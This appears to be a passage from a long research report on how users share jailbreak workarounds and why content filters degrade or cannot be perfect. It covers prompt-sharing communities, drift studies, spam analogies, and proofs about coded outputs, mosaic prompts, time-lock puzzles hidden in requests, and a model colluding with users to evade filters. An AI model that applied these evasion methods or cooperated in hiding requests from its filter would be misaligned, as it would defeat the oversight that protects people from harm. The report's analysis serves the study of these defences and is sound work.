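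Some users repeat a request many times but misread the result. A participant in the interview study described people who got a toxic answer 12 times out of 100 and announced that the model was 12% toxic. They had measured the elicitation probability of one request. With 100 attempts, the true value could easily be anywhere from 7% to 20%, and the result is almost no guide to how the model responds to other requests.

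Failures are ambiguous too, because users can't tell whether the developer has fixed a workaround or the attempt was just unlucky. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed reduced this uncertainty by running a model with hidden instructions they had written themselves. They could then check whether an attempt had overridden the instructions, but the result might not apply to a commercial product with different ones.

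Sharing can make up for some of this, because it combines many people's attempts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where members voted prompts up or down depending on whether they worked. Members could change their votes later, so a prompt that stopped working after a company's fix could lose support. But the site listed the most popular prompts first, so more people tried them and voted on them. A useful new prompt near the bottom might get too few votes to show that it was better. Shen and colleagues found that discussions under shared prompts on other sites were often about whether the prompts worked.

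### From forums to websites

The most detailed record of how workarounds spread covers ChatGPT's first year. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, three websites, two public datasets and six servers on Discord, a chat service whose groups usually require an invitation.

At least 803 accounts had shared workarounds, 79% of them only once, which supports the picture of a crowd of amateurs. But 28 accounts kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most active one posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

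Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar text into 131 families to trace how they spread. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families on average involved two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger families on average reached seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on and modify the prompts that work, while the others soon disappear. This is plausible, but luck may also play a part, because a mediocre prompt that reaches a large forum early will attract more people to improve it.

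Families usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large family began on Reddit on 8 January 2023 and spread to other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. It stopped spreading after October, possibly because of OpenAI's fixes.

Some groups deliberately slowed the spread. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found messages asking members not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Secrecy makes a workaround last longer because the company has fewer chances to see it, but it also lets fewer people use or improve it. The 23-day average covers only groups that the researchers could find and enter, so it leaves out the most secretive ones.

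From September 2023, more than 75% of the workarounds came from websites, where some users packaged a prompt with a model and offered the two as a service. Forums became more of a place to advertise them.

No later study seems to have repeated these measurements, but the public audience for workarounds has grown. Reddit's main forum for ChatGPT workarounds had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues counted them. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that it had more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, and that X was changing its rules to make such activity punishable. Membership is a loose measure of activity because many members only read and some accounts are abandoned. The ban removed a large public collection of workarounds, but it also closed a place where companies could watch for new ones, and some members have probably moved to private groups.

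### Puzzles and manners on Sora

Workarounds for video generators spread more casually, in the comments under other people's videos. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*. Some commenters treated the restrictions as puzzles. They exchanged ways to reword or disguise a request to get it past the filter without changing its meaning, and built a shared vocabulary as they learned what the filter would accept.

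In many of the comments, frustrated users complained that Sora had blocked innocent videos without explanation, that the rules kept changing and that they had no way to appeal. The researchers conclude that many users objected to the secrecy and inconsistency of the moderation rather than to moderation itself.

404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that people filled the Sora app with copyrighted characters and fake scenes of OpenAI's chief executive in its first days. About a week after the launch, users were struggling to generate anything without an error, and Sora was blocking even some characters in the public domain. 404 Media also found that users were getting past the new restrictions with indirect wording, as users of other image generators had done.

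Commenters also told each other to stop using celebrities' faces without consent, and called it wrong to make real people appear to say things they had never said. One objected to a video of a dead person, writing "This ain't how you respect the deceased." Yet the same community could help a user generate a forbidden cartoon character. These users seem to have considered copying a cartoon, which may infringe a company's rights, much less serious than humiliating someone.

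The study can't show how common either attitude was. The researchers read only English comments, excluding very short ones, on videos with at least ten comments. They looked for themes but did not count how many people expressed each one. A person who uses Sora to humiliate an acquaintance would also be unlikely to explain the method under a public video.

### Curious, frustrated and abusive users

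Curious users want to know what the model will do, and often care little about the output itself. This group includes most of the people in the interview study and the survey respondents who were testing limits or amusing themselves. They are good at finding workarounds because they are willing to spend hours on something with no practical use, and they publish the results because they enjoy having an audience.

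Frustrated users want a particular output and see the restriction as a mistake or an intrusion. Some have run into false positives, while others have lost a feature they used to have. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romantic relationships with chatbots, describes users upset that companies appeared to have tightened limits on sexual or violent role-play. One complained that he could no longer even kiss his virtual partner's neck. Many such posts asked for or recommended services with looser rules, so frustration can lead users to switch services as well as look for workarounds.

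Abusive users want outputs that they can use to harm someone. The clearest recent evidence is about fake sexual images of real people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) analysed 24,105 items from a 4chan message board over 41 days. Most targets were no longer celebrities, which suggests that the abuse now reaches into everyday relationships. About 23% of requests for images got a response, and a small group of active providers supplied a disproportionate share of the responses.

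These providers mostly used open models with weak safeguards, and modified versions and tutorials that other people had published. Someone who runs an unfiltered model at home doesn't need a workaround, so a better filter on a commercial product would not stop them. It might still stop people who lack the skill or equipment to run their own.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes how this kind of abuse keeps going online. Requesters ask for help, educators answer their questions, and promoters post referral links to commercial apps that make the images. On Reddit, most of this activity concerned the apps. In one exchange from October 2025, a user asked what had happened to a vanished app, and another complained about losing unused credits. The ten posts with referral links that drew the most replies had 2,091 replies in total, 49% of which linked to commercial apps. Promoters have a financial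 reason to keep recruiting, unlike curious users, who mostly pass on workarounds for attention or amusement.

Nobody knows what share of the people who try workarounds belongs to each group. Grosse and Ebert did not list a harmful aim as a possible answer, and few people would have admitted to one. Even if they had asked and everyone had answered honestly, finding no abusive users among the 231 people who had tried workarounds would only have ruled out shares above about 1.3%. That would still allow for up to 65,000 abusive users among five million people in Britain alone.

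Public posts are no better for estimating shares, because people choose what to discuss in public. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for users of companion chatbots, fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships were mainly about sexual role-play. The study warns that this figure doesn't measure how many people use the chatbots for sex, since they may keep that to themselves. People who abuse others have even more reason to hide it.

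The groups also overlap. A curious user may become frustrated after repeated refusals, and an abusive one may use a method that somebody else posted as a joke. A company can sometimes infer a motive from the request, for example when a user uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude image, but many requests contain no such clue.

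## Why do fixed filters become less effective over time?

A static filter always makes the same decision about the same text, but users gradually send requests that differ from those it was built on. Researchers call this change distribution shift. Some of it comes from users who reword blocked requests and share the versions that work. The rest is unrelated to workarounds and occurs as people pick up new slang, ask about new events and find new uses for a chatbot.

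A filter's catch rate is a weighted average. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of forbidden requests that belong to each kind, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the chances that the filter catches each kind, then

catch rate = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

A static filter's c values don't change. Its overall catch rate falls because users send more of the kinds of requests it catches poorly. False positives can also rise if users send more of the harmless requests it wrongly blocks. Even if users' behavior stays the same, a filter can become outdated when the company changes its rules.

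### What each kind of filter can miss

A word list detects only the terms on it. It misses a question about a poison if the question is in a language the list doesn't cover, or uses a slang name that became popular after the company wrote the list. It also can't check a photograph of a handwritten question or a voice message unless other software first turns it into text.

A filter that compares embeddings can recognise a paraphrase only if the embedding model gives the paraphrase numbers close to those of a stored request. This is less likely in a language the model has seen little of, and a forbidden subject that nobody has stored may have no close match. The stored numbers also depend on the model that produced them. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that classifiers built on a language model's embeddings typically rely on those embeddings staying about the same when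 the developer updates the model. If the embeddings change, the filter can get worse even if users' requests stay the same.

A classifier learns which features separate forbidden from permitted requests in its training examples. Some of these features relate to meaning, but others are incidental, such as a stock phrase that many forbidden requests happened to share. The classifier may rely on either kind, because both work during training. When users drop the stock phrase, the classifier loses part of its evidence, even though the request still means the same thing.

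In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two gaps they found while running a filter at Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen. In one, users put a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar form, such as an old literary style. In the other, the wording is ordinary but the subject is new to the filter. For instance, a bank using the product might notice that the filter was passing requests for help with gambling because it had never learned that gambling was forbidden.

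### Most filters are static

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI researchers and practitioners. In the resulting report, François and colleagues conclude that most content filters are static and may not work well in new settings. For example, some classifiers are trained on plain text but then used on conversations. Most are also trained on a fixed set of policies, which may differ from those of the company that installs them. Such a filter can therefore suit a new product poorly from the start, even before users change their behaviour.

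Of the 20 filters for open models in their survey, 13 worked only in English, one could process images, and none covered speech or video. Newer filters have appeared, so these counts are out of date, but a company that adds a voice feature to a chatbot still has to check whether its old filter can handle speech. An unfamiliar language can also increase false positives. François and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective API, Google's classifier for toxic comments, blocks more content in German than in other languages.

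The convening did not measure how quickly a static filter declines. For that, a researcher needs requests with dates on them.

### Ten months of workarounds

The most direct measurement comes from *JailbreaksOverTime*, a paper that Julien Piet and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, published in April 2025. Real traffic from a chatbot company would have been the best test, but privacy rules prevented the researchers from using it. They collected 3,900 workaround prompts and 19,650 harmless requests from three sources, all dated between February and December 2023.

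Most of the workarounds came from JailbreakChat, a website where members voted on prompts. The researchers took 76 prompts from 188 archived copies of the site and used the votes to simulate what people would have sent. They drew ten prompts for each day, which gave about 3,000 examples. Half the time, on average, they favoured prompts with the most net votes, as a novice might. Otherwise they favoured those whose votes were rising fastest, as an experienced user might. Another 900 or so examples came from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered by Shen and colleagues. Many of its labels were unsuitable for training a detector, so the researchers rechecked them, largely by hand. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a set of real users' conversations with a public chatbot, after the researchers had found and relabelled 54 workarounds among them.

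Piet and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to detect workarounds, using human labels from the first month only, and tested it on the other nine months. They compared three versions of the detector. They never updated the first, and they retrained the second every week with correct labels for every request received so far. They also retrained the third every week, but they let it label the new requests itself and treated its labels as correct.

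To make the comparison fair, they set the threshold of each version so that it wrongly flagged the same share of harmless requests. The main results use a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Version | Caught at 0.1% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| Retrained weekly, correct labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Retrained weekly, its own labels | 99.7% | 99.8% |

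At 0.1%, retraining reduced the share of missed workarounds from 4.2% to 0.3%. The gap was wider by the last month, when the fixed detector missed 5.5% and the one trained on its own labels still missed only 0.3%. The fixed detector had missed about 0.2% at the start, so its misses per million workaround attempts would have risen from about 2,000 to 55,000.

The estimate for the fixed detector is uncertain by about 2 percentage points, possibly because 0.1% of the harmless requests is fewer than 20, so a few unusual ones can move the threshold. The direction of the result is still clear.

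The self-trained detector could stay up to date without new human labels because the workarounds changed slowly. Most new prompts were similar enough to old ones for last week's detector to label them correctly, and training on them prepared it for slightly different ones the week after. However, the method needed enough human labels at the start. With one week of them instead of a month, the detector could not reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of workarounds with weekly retraining but only 95.5% with retraining every two months, the same as with no retraining.

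Self-training also failed when the change was abrupt. Piet and colleagues tried two types of machine-generated workaround that were absent from their data, and the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of those that had produced harmful answers. A separate method tests a suspicious prompt's effects instead of its wording, by replacing the harmful question in it with ten others and counting how many types of harm the model's answers contain. It caught 51% and 79% of the same workarounds, and its performance did not decline over the ten months. But it missed about 4% of the successful workarounds in the main data even at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the researchers recommend it as a supplement.

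The data may make retraining look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the examples came from 76 prompts, each repeated roughly 40 times with different harmful questions attached, so a retrained detector was often tested on prompts it had already trained on. Real users often edit the prompts they copy. The study also assumes that nobody was trying to get past the detector itself. Some real users do, which would probably make a fixed filter lose effectiveness faster. The study did not cover workarounds that unfold over several messages or serve only one purpose, and these may change at a different rate.

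### How a small monthly change adds up

A simple model shows what faster change would do. Suppose that a filter catches 95% of forbidden requests in familiar wordings and 40% of those in new ones. At first every wording is familiar, and each month users replace a tenth of the remaining familiar wordings with new ones. After t months the familiar share is 0.9^t, so

catch rate = 0.95 × 0.9^t + 0.40 × (1 − 0.9^t) = 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.9^t

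| Months since release | Familiar wordings | Forbidden requests caught | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 50 |
| 3 | 73% | 80% | 199 |
| 6 | 53% | 69% | 308 |
| 12 | 28% | 56% | 445 |
| 24 | 8% | 44% | 556 |

After a year, the unchanged filter catches about 56% of forbidden requests and misses almost nine times as many as at the start. The catch rate falls fastest at the beginning, by 5.5 percentage points in the first month and only 1.7 in the twelfth, because fewer familiar wordings remain to be replaced each month. In this model, it never falls below 40%. If the company retrained the filter every month until it caught 95% of the latest wordings too, the catch rate would never drop below 89.5%.

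These numbers are invented, and the decline that Piet and colleagues measured was much gentler, from 99.8% to 94.5% over nine months. The same formula fits that decline in more than one way. Users could have replaced about 1% of wordings a month while the detector caught 40% of the new ones, or they could have replaced 10% a month while it caught 91%. A company can't tell from the overall catch rate whether users are changing their wordings slowly or the detector catches new wordings well. It needs to know which, because a detector that works only because users change slowly will fail when they speed up.

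The company may not notice the decline. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, explain that when new harmful requests slip past a classifier, they count as ordinary passed traffic and leave the number of blocks unchanged. In the example above, new wordings replace old ones, so blocks would instead fall from 950 to 555 per 1,000 forbidden requests. A manager who looked only at the number of blocks could conclude that users were behaving better.

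One way to detect the change is to measure how unusual incoming requests are. Ming and colleagues calculate the average distance between each conversation's embedding and those of its ten nearest training examples. They keep the conversations for which this distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training examples themselves, group similar ones together, and send any group of at least 30 to human reviewers. Human review is essential because a new group might reflect a new kind of harm or a harmless new hobby.

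Sandoval and Topcu built an alarm that uses a classifier's internal calculations to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. They tested it by mixing requests from ten categories of harm into ordinary traffic in gradually increasing amounts. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, but in the median run only after the added requests had reached 11.5% of traffic. On a service where one request in 10,000 is forbidden, a new workaround could become very popular among the people who want one without coming near 11.5% of traffic.

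### Could a broad classifier do without updates?

A developer might argue for a better classifier instead of constant retraining. A large language model is trained on text in many languages, styles and subjects before anyone adapts it as a filter, so it may recognise a forbidden request in a form that was missing from the filter's own training examples. Developers can also broaden those examples, for instance by generating them from written rules. Retraining also costs money and can introduce new errors.

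The fixed detector in the Berkeley study still caught 94.5% of workarounds in the last month, which would be good enough for a filter against swearing. Sandoval and Topcu found that a classifier often contains useful information that its final decision doesn't use. They left Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, unchanged and added a small layer that reads its internal calculations and reverses decisions that are probably wrong. When they introduced new categories of harm in 100 simulated episodes, updating only the added layer restored the earlier standard in 79 of them, or 87 with more labelled examples.

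But the added layer still needed an alarm, fresh labels and an update each time, so this supports making updates less demanding, not skipping them. The categories were new to the added layer, but Meta may have trained Llama-Guard-3 on similar material, so subjects new to both could be harder to handle.

Size alone does not seem to be enough either. Ming and colleagues retrained their own 1.7-billion-parameter filter on six new threats, and it did better on those threats than static filters of up to 9 billion parameters. The test favoured their filter because they had trained it for exactly these threats and built the test sets themselves, and several of them work for the company that sells it. Still, if breadth made updates unnecessary, the larger filters should have done as well without retraining.

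New threats also arrived faster than people could handle them by hand. Sangfor's staff used to spend a few days to a couple of weeks on each one and could handle three or four a month. In two months of 2026, after the company had automated most of the work, it recorded 15. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that individual repairs can be small. Its filter reached its best performance against most new waves of workarounds after a median of two rounds of updates, although the slowest took 38. Versions without updates did not improve.

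*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) reports that recent surveys of filters still list new jailbreak strategies as an important challenge after release. A broad classifier probably needs fewer updates than a narrow one, particularly against small changes in wording. How many updates it can skip depends on how much harm a missed request can do.

### What spam filters can teach

Email providers have faced a similar problem for decades. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Tom Fawcett, then a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, argued that other researchers were wrong to treat spam as a fixed classification problem. He tracked words in an archive of spam from 2002 and found that some, such as "free" and "click", recurred all year. Others appeared in short bursts, including "Lagos" and "beneficiary" during a wave of letters about Nigerian bank accounts. A filter trained before that wave would have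 had little data linking either word to spam, and one trained during it would have learned to rely on words that soon lost most of their value for detecting spam.

Senders also deliberately change their messages to evade filters. *Visual Spoofing in content based spam detection* (2020) tested classifiers that sorted almost all email correctly. When the spam contained characters that were rare or absent in the training data, the classifiers' recall fell by about half, though people could still understand the messages. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review of the field, calls the contest an arms race and notes that models built on old data become less accurate. *SpamDam* (2024) trained several detectors for spam text messages on data from different periods and found that some lost much more recall than others on later messages. It recommends continual retraining on fresh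 spam.

Spam resembles workarounds in that the purpose of a message stays the same while its form changes, some of the change is deliberate, and a filter trained once goes out of date. Spam is also an encouraging example, because regular filter updates have kept email usable. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) calls spam classification a solved problem for most modern email systems.

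The same paper argues that chatbot companies can't expect equal success because they don't get as many labelled examples as email providers do. People report spam because it annoys them, but someone who gets a forbidden answer from a chatbot wanted that answer and has no reason to report it.

Spam is also common. For one user whose records Fawcett examined, it made up between 32% and 90% of each day's email. Even at 32%, if a filter caught 95% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of other mail, nearly 98% of the messages it flagged would be spam. If a chatbot filter had the same error rates and one request in 10,000 were forbidden, fewer than 1% of the requests it flagged would be forbidden. A company that retrained the filter on those flags without checking them would mostly be training it to block harmless requests.

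Spammers usually have to send a message to huge numbers of people to make money, so providers get many copies to learn from, and the spammers may not find out which copies arrived. A chatbot user sees at once whether a request worked and can revise it within seconds. However, the chatbot company can filter the answers as well as the requests.

Errors also have different consequences for spam filters and chatbot filters. Fawcett considered losing a legitimate email usually far worse than letting spam through, since an unwanted advertisement is only slightly irritating. An email provider can therefore set a lenient threshold and accept that some of each new wave of spam will reach inboxes until the next update. A chatbot company can less easily accept such delays when its filter guards against more serious harm.

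## Could any filter catch every forbidden request?

Regular updates can help a filter keep up with users' workarounds, but they can't make it perfect. Since 2023, researchers have proved several limits on what filters and safety training can do, each under its own assumptions. These proofs concern the worst case, so they establish that failures exist but not how often users will encounter them.

### What undecidable means

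A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single procedure can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable, because a computer can try every possible divisor. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that some questions are undecidable. His best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever.

Suppose a checker could always correctly predict whether a program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the checker's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When the programmer gives the contrary program its own text, the checker's answer is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

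The halting problem also limits filters. Suppose a filter must block every program that would ever print the word "cake" and allow all others. Hiding any program's output and adding a last line that prints "cake" creates a new program that prints the word if and only if the original stops. A perfect filter would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Running the program first isn't enough, because a program that has printed nothing for a year might still print "cake" tomorrow. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

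### Judging the meaning of an output

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to language models. It defines censorship as a function that leaves permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. A rule about form, such as a ban on certain words, is decidable because a computer can search for the words. But language models also write programs, and a company may want to forbid some programs because of what they do. By Rice's theorem, no filter can classify every possible program correctly under such a rule.

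*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no finite list of banned programs, however long, can include every dangerous one, just as no finite list could include every program that prints "cake".

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length. They therefore proved another theorem for outputs of limited length. It rests on three assumptions:

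1. A forbidden text is still forbidden after someone puts it into a reversible code, if the recipient can decode it.
2. The model can put its output into any such code when a user asks.
3. The filter checks only the output and has no information about which codes the user can reverse.

Suppose two friends have agreed that "the roses are out" means "the surprise party is on Friday". A stranger who reads the message cannot tell that it is about a party. Under the three assumptions, any harmless-looking output could be a forbidden one in code, so the only consistent rules are to permit every output or to permit none.

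This standard is very strict, because it forbids any text from which the user might decode something forbidden. Cake recipes almost never hide a coded message, and a filter that blocked only texts that were probably coded could still be useful. Glukhov and colleagues also note that models may make mistakes when they apply a complicated transformation, though access to other software could help. The theorem does not cover filters that read the request as well as the output, but the researchers argue that such filters would still face undecidability.

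They also argue that users can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one, a method they call a mosaic prompt. For example, a homework helper might refuse to write whole essays but agree to write an outline or a single paragraph. A student could ask for the parts in separate conversations and join them. A filter that checks each output separately would find nothing wrong. In principle, two different permitted outputs are enough to convey any text, because two symbols can encode any message.

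The user still has to know how the parts fit together. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet doesn't help someone who doesn't already know what to write, so Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk has to be assessed case by case. They conclude that companies should treat filtering as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than rely on ever better classifiers.

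### When the filter is much faster than the model

Undecidability applies even to filters with unlimited time. A real filter has to run quickly and use little compute, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit that follows from these constraints in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

The main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. More computers don't solve it much faster, because each step depends on the one before. Someone could use such a puzzle on Monday to lock a birthday message that the recipient's computer can't open until about Friday.

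Ball and colleagues use a puzzle that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. A toy version starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They subtract 1 from each prime and multiply the results to get 60, divide 2¹⁰ by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. Even for a billion squarings, the shortcut takes only a few dozen steps.

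Anyone can find the prime factors of 77, but in a real puzzle the number has hundreds of digits and only the person who made it knows its factors. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to do nearly all the squarings in order. Decades of experience support this assumption, but nobody has proved it, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle.

The theorem concerns a company that uses a filter to check requests to a powerful model it doesn't fully trust. The filter's developers can test the model while they train the filter, but the filter can't inspect the model's parameters when it is in use. It must also let through nearly all innocent requests, which rules out simply blocking everything. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, Ball and colleagues prove that there is some model and some source of harmful requests for which:

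- the model gives harmful answers to the harmful requests;
- it behaves normally on almost all the innocent ones;
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the two sources appreciably better than by guessing.

The proof relies on sampling, which turns random numbers into text. It replaces the random numbers used to generate an ordinary-looking request with a puzzle that contains a harmful request and is almost indistinguishable from random numbers. The resulting text looks like an innocent request, but a specially designed model can recover the puzzle, solve it and answer the hidden request. If a much faster filter could detect these requests, it could extract information about the puzzle without the computation needed to solve it, which contradicts the cryptographic assumption.

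Here, "much faster" means that if the puzzle takes t steps, the filter takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the puzzle took a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters that took far fewer than a thousand. So it may not apply to a filter that is only ten times faster than the model.

The theorem also leaves open whether a filter as capable as the model could work. Ball and colleagues object that a company with such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would have to ensure the filter itself was safe. These practical objections are reasonable but don't rule out such a filter, and a company might accept the extra cost to screen requests about the most dangerous subjects.

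They also prove that slower filters can fail if the model cooperates with malicious users. This holds for any filter on requests that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In one version of the result, the model and the user share a secret key. In another, the model has a public key that anyone can use to hide a request from the filter.

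Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters on outputs. For any model that meets certain technical conditions, there is another model, and a way of measuring harm, for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the theorem shows only that some such model and measure exist, and computing the measure could take an impractically long time. They acknowledge that filtering outputs is easy when harm is easy to recognise. They are more concerned about outputs such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Instructions for poisoning someone are easier to recognise, because they have to be clear enough for the user to follow.

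Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) described the work as arguing that the filters on systems like ChatGPT can never be completely safe. The main theorem proves only that some models can't have a reliable fast filter, not that ChatGPT is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. In 2016, for instance, an attacker used a seemingly contrived flaw to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. Such cases are a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but they don't show that it applies to existing models.

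### Making an unlikely behaviour more likely

The model's own refusals have limits too. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a weighted mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved one. Suppose a company doesn't want its assistant to talk like a pirate, but pirate novels in the training data have left it with a small pirate part. Let α be the initial weight of that part, P₋(s) the probability it gives to a text s, and P₊(s) the probability the well-behaved part gives to the same text. After the model has received s, the odds that it continues as a pirate are

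odds = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If s is much more typical of a pirate, the second fraction is large and can outweigh a tiny α. Wolf and colleagues use β for the minimum amount by which each sentence from the pirate part raises the logarithm of this fraction on average. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by roughly e^β or more. If α is one in a million and β is 2, every sentence multiplies the odds by about 7.4:

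| Sentences in the request | Weight of the pirate part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

To state the theorem, Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They assume that α and β are above zero, and that the bad part's average score never exceeds some negative number γ, whatever the request. Then for any small ε above zero (unrelated to the ε of Ball and colleagues), there is a request that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is at most about

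(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

In the pirate example, with ε at 0.1, the required length is about nine sentences. It depends on the logarithm of α, so making the pirate part a thousand times rarer adds only three or four more. Sampling 1,000 answers and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds the same number. A hidden instruction to behave well also increases the required length, roughly in proportion to its own length, and the model's earlier good answers in a conversation have a similar effect.

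Wolf and colleagues tested these ideas on a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. They couldn't isolate its bad part, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and sampled text from that instead. They estimated from their measurements that the original model would begin to behave like the copy after about three sentences, and its behaviour did change around then. A hidden instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. Later models have had much more safety training, so these lengths don't apply to current products.

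The abstract describes the theorem as covering any behaviour with a nonzero probability. This would include almost any behaviour, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But the theorem requires the bad behaviour to come from a distinct part of the model that a request can favour. A model that made a certain spelling mistake once in a million words, regardless of the context, might have no such part. The theorem also leaves out any separate filter, which might block the request or the answer. Wolf and colleagues add that limiting the length of requests could in theory protect a well-trained model.

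### From a proof to a failure rate

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) connect several of these results and explain what they imply in practice. They prove that if a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter on its outputs exists only if the company's rule is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that never lets a forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones.

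However, a filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a tiny error rate. If it were wrong only about texts longer than a million words, ordinary users would never see an error. Amer and colleagues prove that a filter with a tiny error rate exists for any rule and any fixed pattern of use. Suppose a company will accept wrongly blocking one output in a million. Some finite list of texts accounts for all but a millionth of what the model produces. A filter could pass the permitted texts on the list and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden text through, and it would wrongly block no more than one output in a million. But somebody has to label the list correctly, and for an undecidable rule no single procedure can do this for every possible list.

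It's equally hard to draw practical conclusions from a proof that a perfect filter exists. If a model's answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so in principle a table could record whether each one is forbidden. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, far more than anyone could store.

A low average error rate doesn't protect a company from users who search for the filter's mistakes. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from such a user, and a tenth of those requests produce a forbidden answer that the filter passes. A service with a billion requests a day would then give 10,000 forbidden answers daily, even if the filter handled everyone else's requests correctly. The figure of a tenth doesn't come from any of the theorems. It depends on how much effort it takes to find a request that works, which researchers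 have to measure, just as they had to measure how quickly a fixed detector's performance declines.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) put several kinds of filter around existing models and measured the rate of harmful outputs as the filters examined increasing numbers of candidate answers. The rate fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. This result fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because they identified harmful outputs mainly by keywords, which harmless answers can also contain. The measured rate might therefore have levelled off above zero even if the filters had removed all the real harm.

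Amer and colleagues recommend that rules for filters specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of adversary. If a rule required a model never to produce content with a certain undecidable meaning, a company could not guarantee compliance just by inspecting unrestricted outputs. But it could test whether a filter misses at most one forbidden request in 1,000 from a specified group of testers, and repeat the test as users changed their methods.

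### Where guarantees are still possible

Some rules that can't be enforced by checking a program in advance can be enforced while it runs. No filter can determine for every program whether it will ever print "cake", but a monitor can watch a program run and stop it just before it prints the word. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor makes no mistakes if the company can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can observe and stop every one of them. This is useful for AI systems that run programs, send emails or delete files. It is less useful for a chatbot that must not give users certain information, because the monitor would still have to determine what the text means.

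Restricting what a system can do may also make guarantees possible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no procedure can check whether an arbitrary AI model behaves as intended, but argue that developers could guarantee this by design. They would build the system entirely from operations already proved safe and require every run to stop after a finite number of steps. Companies don't build today's large language models this way, and developers would still have to define what counts as safe.

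A safeguard can also read the model's internal calculations, in which case some of the assumptions made by Glukhov and colleagues and by Ball and colleagues no longer apply. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a method that uses these calculations to steer answers away from harmful content. The method offers no worst-case guarantee, because it is developed from a limited number of examples and a model can still produce harmful text from an internal state that the method classifies as safe. Its developers still consider it useful in practice, and cite evidence that similar classifiers already work in safety systems for leading commercial models.

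## What happened when companies tightened filters after public failures?

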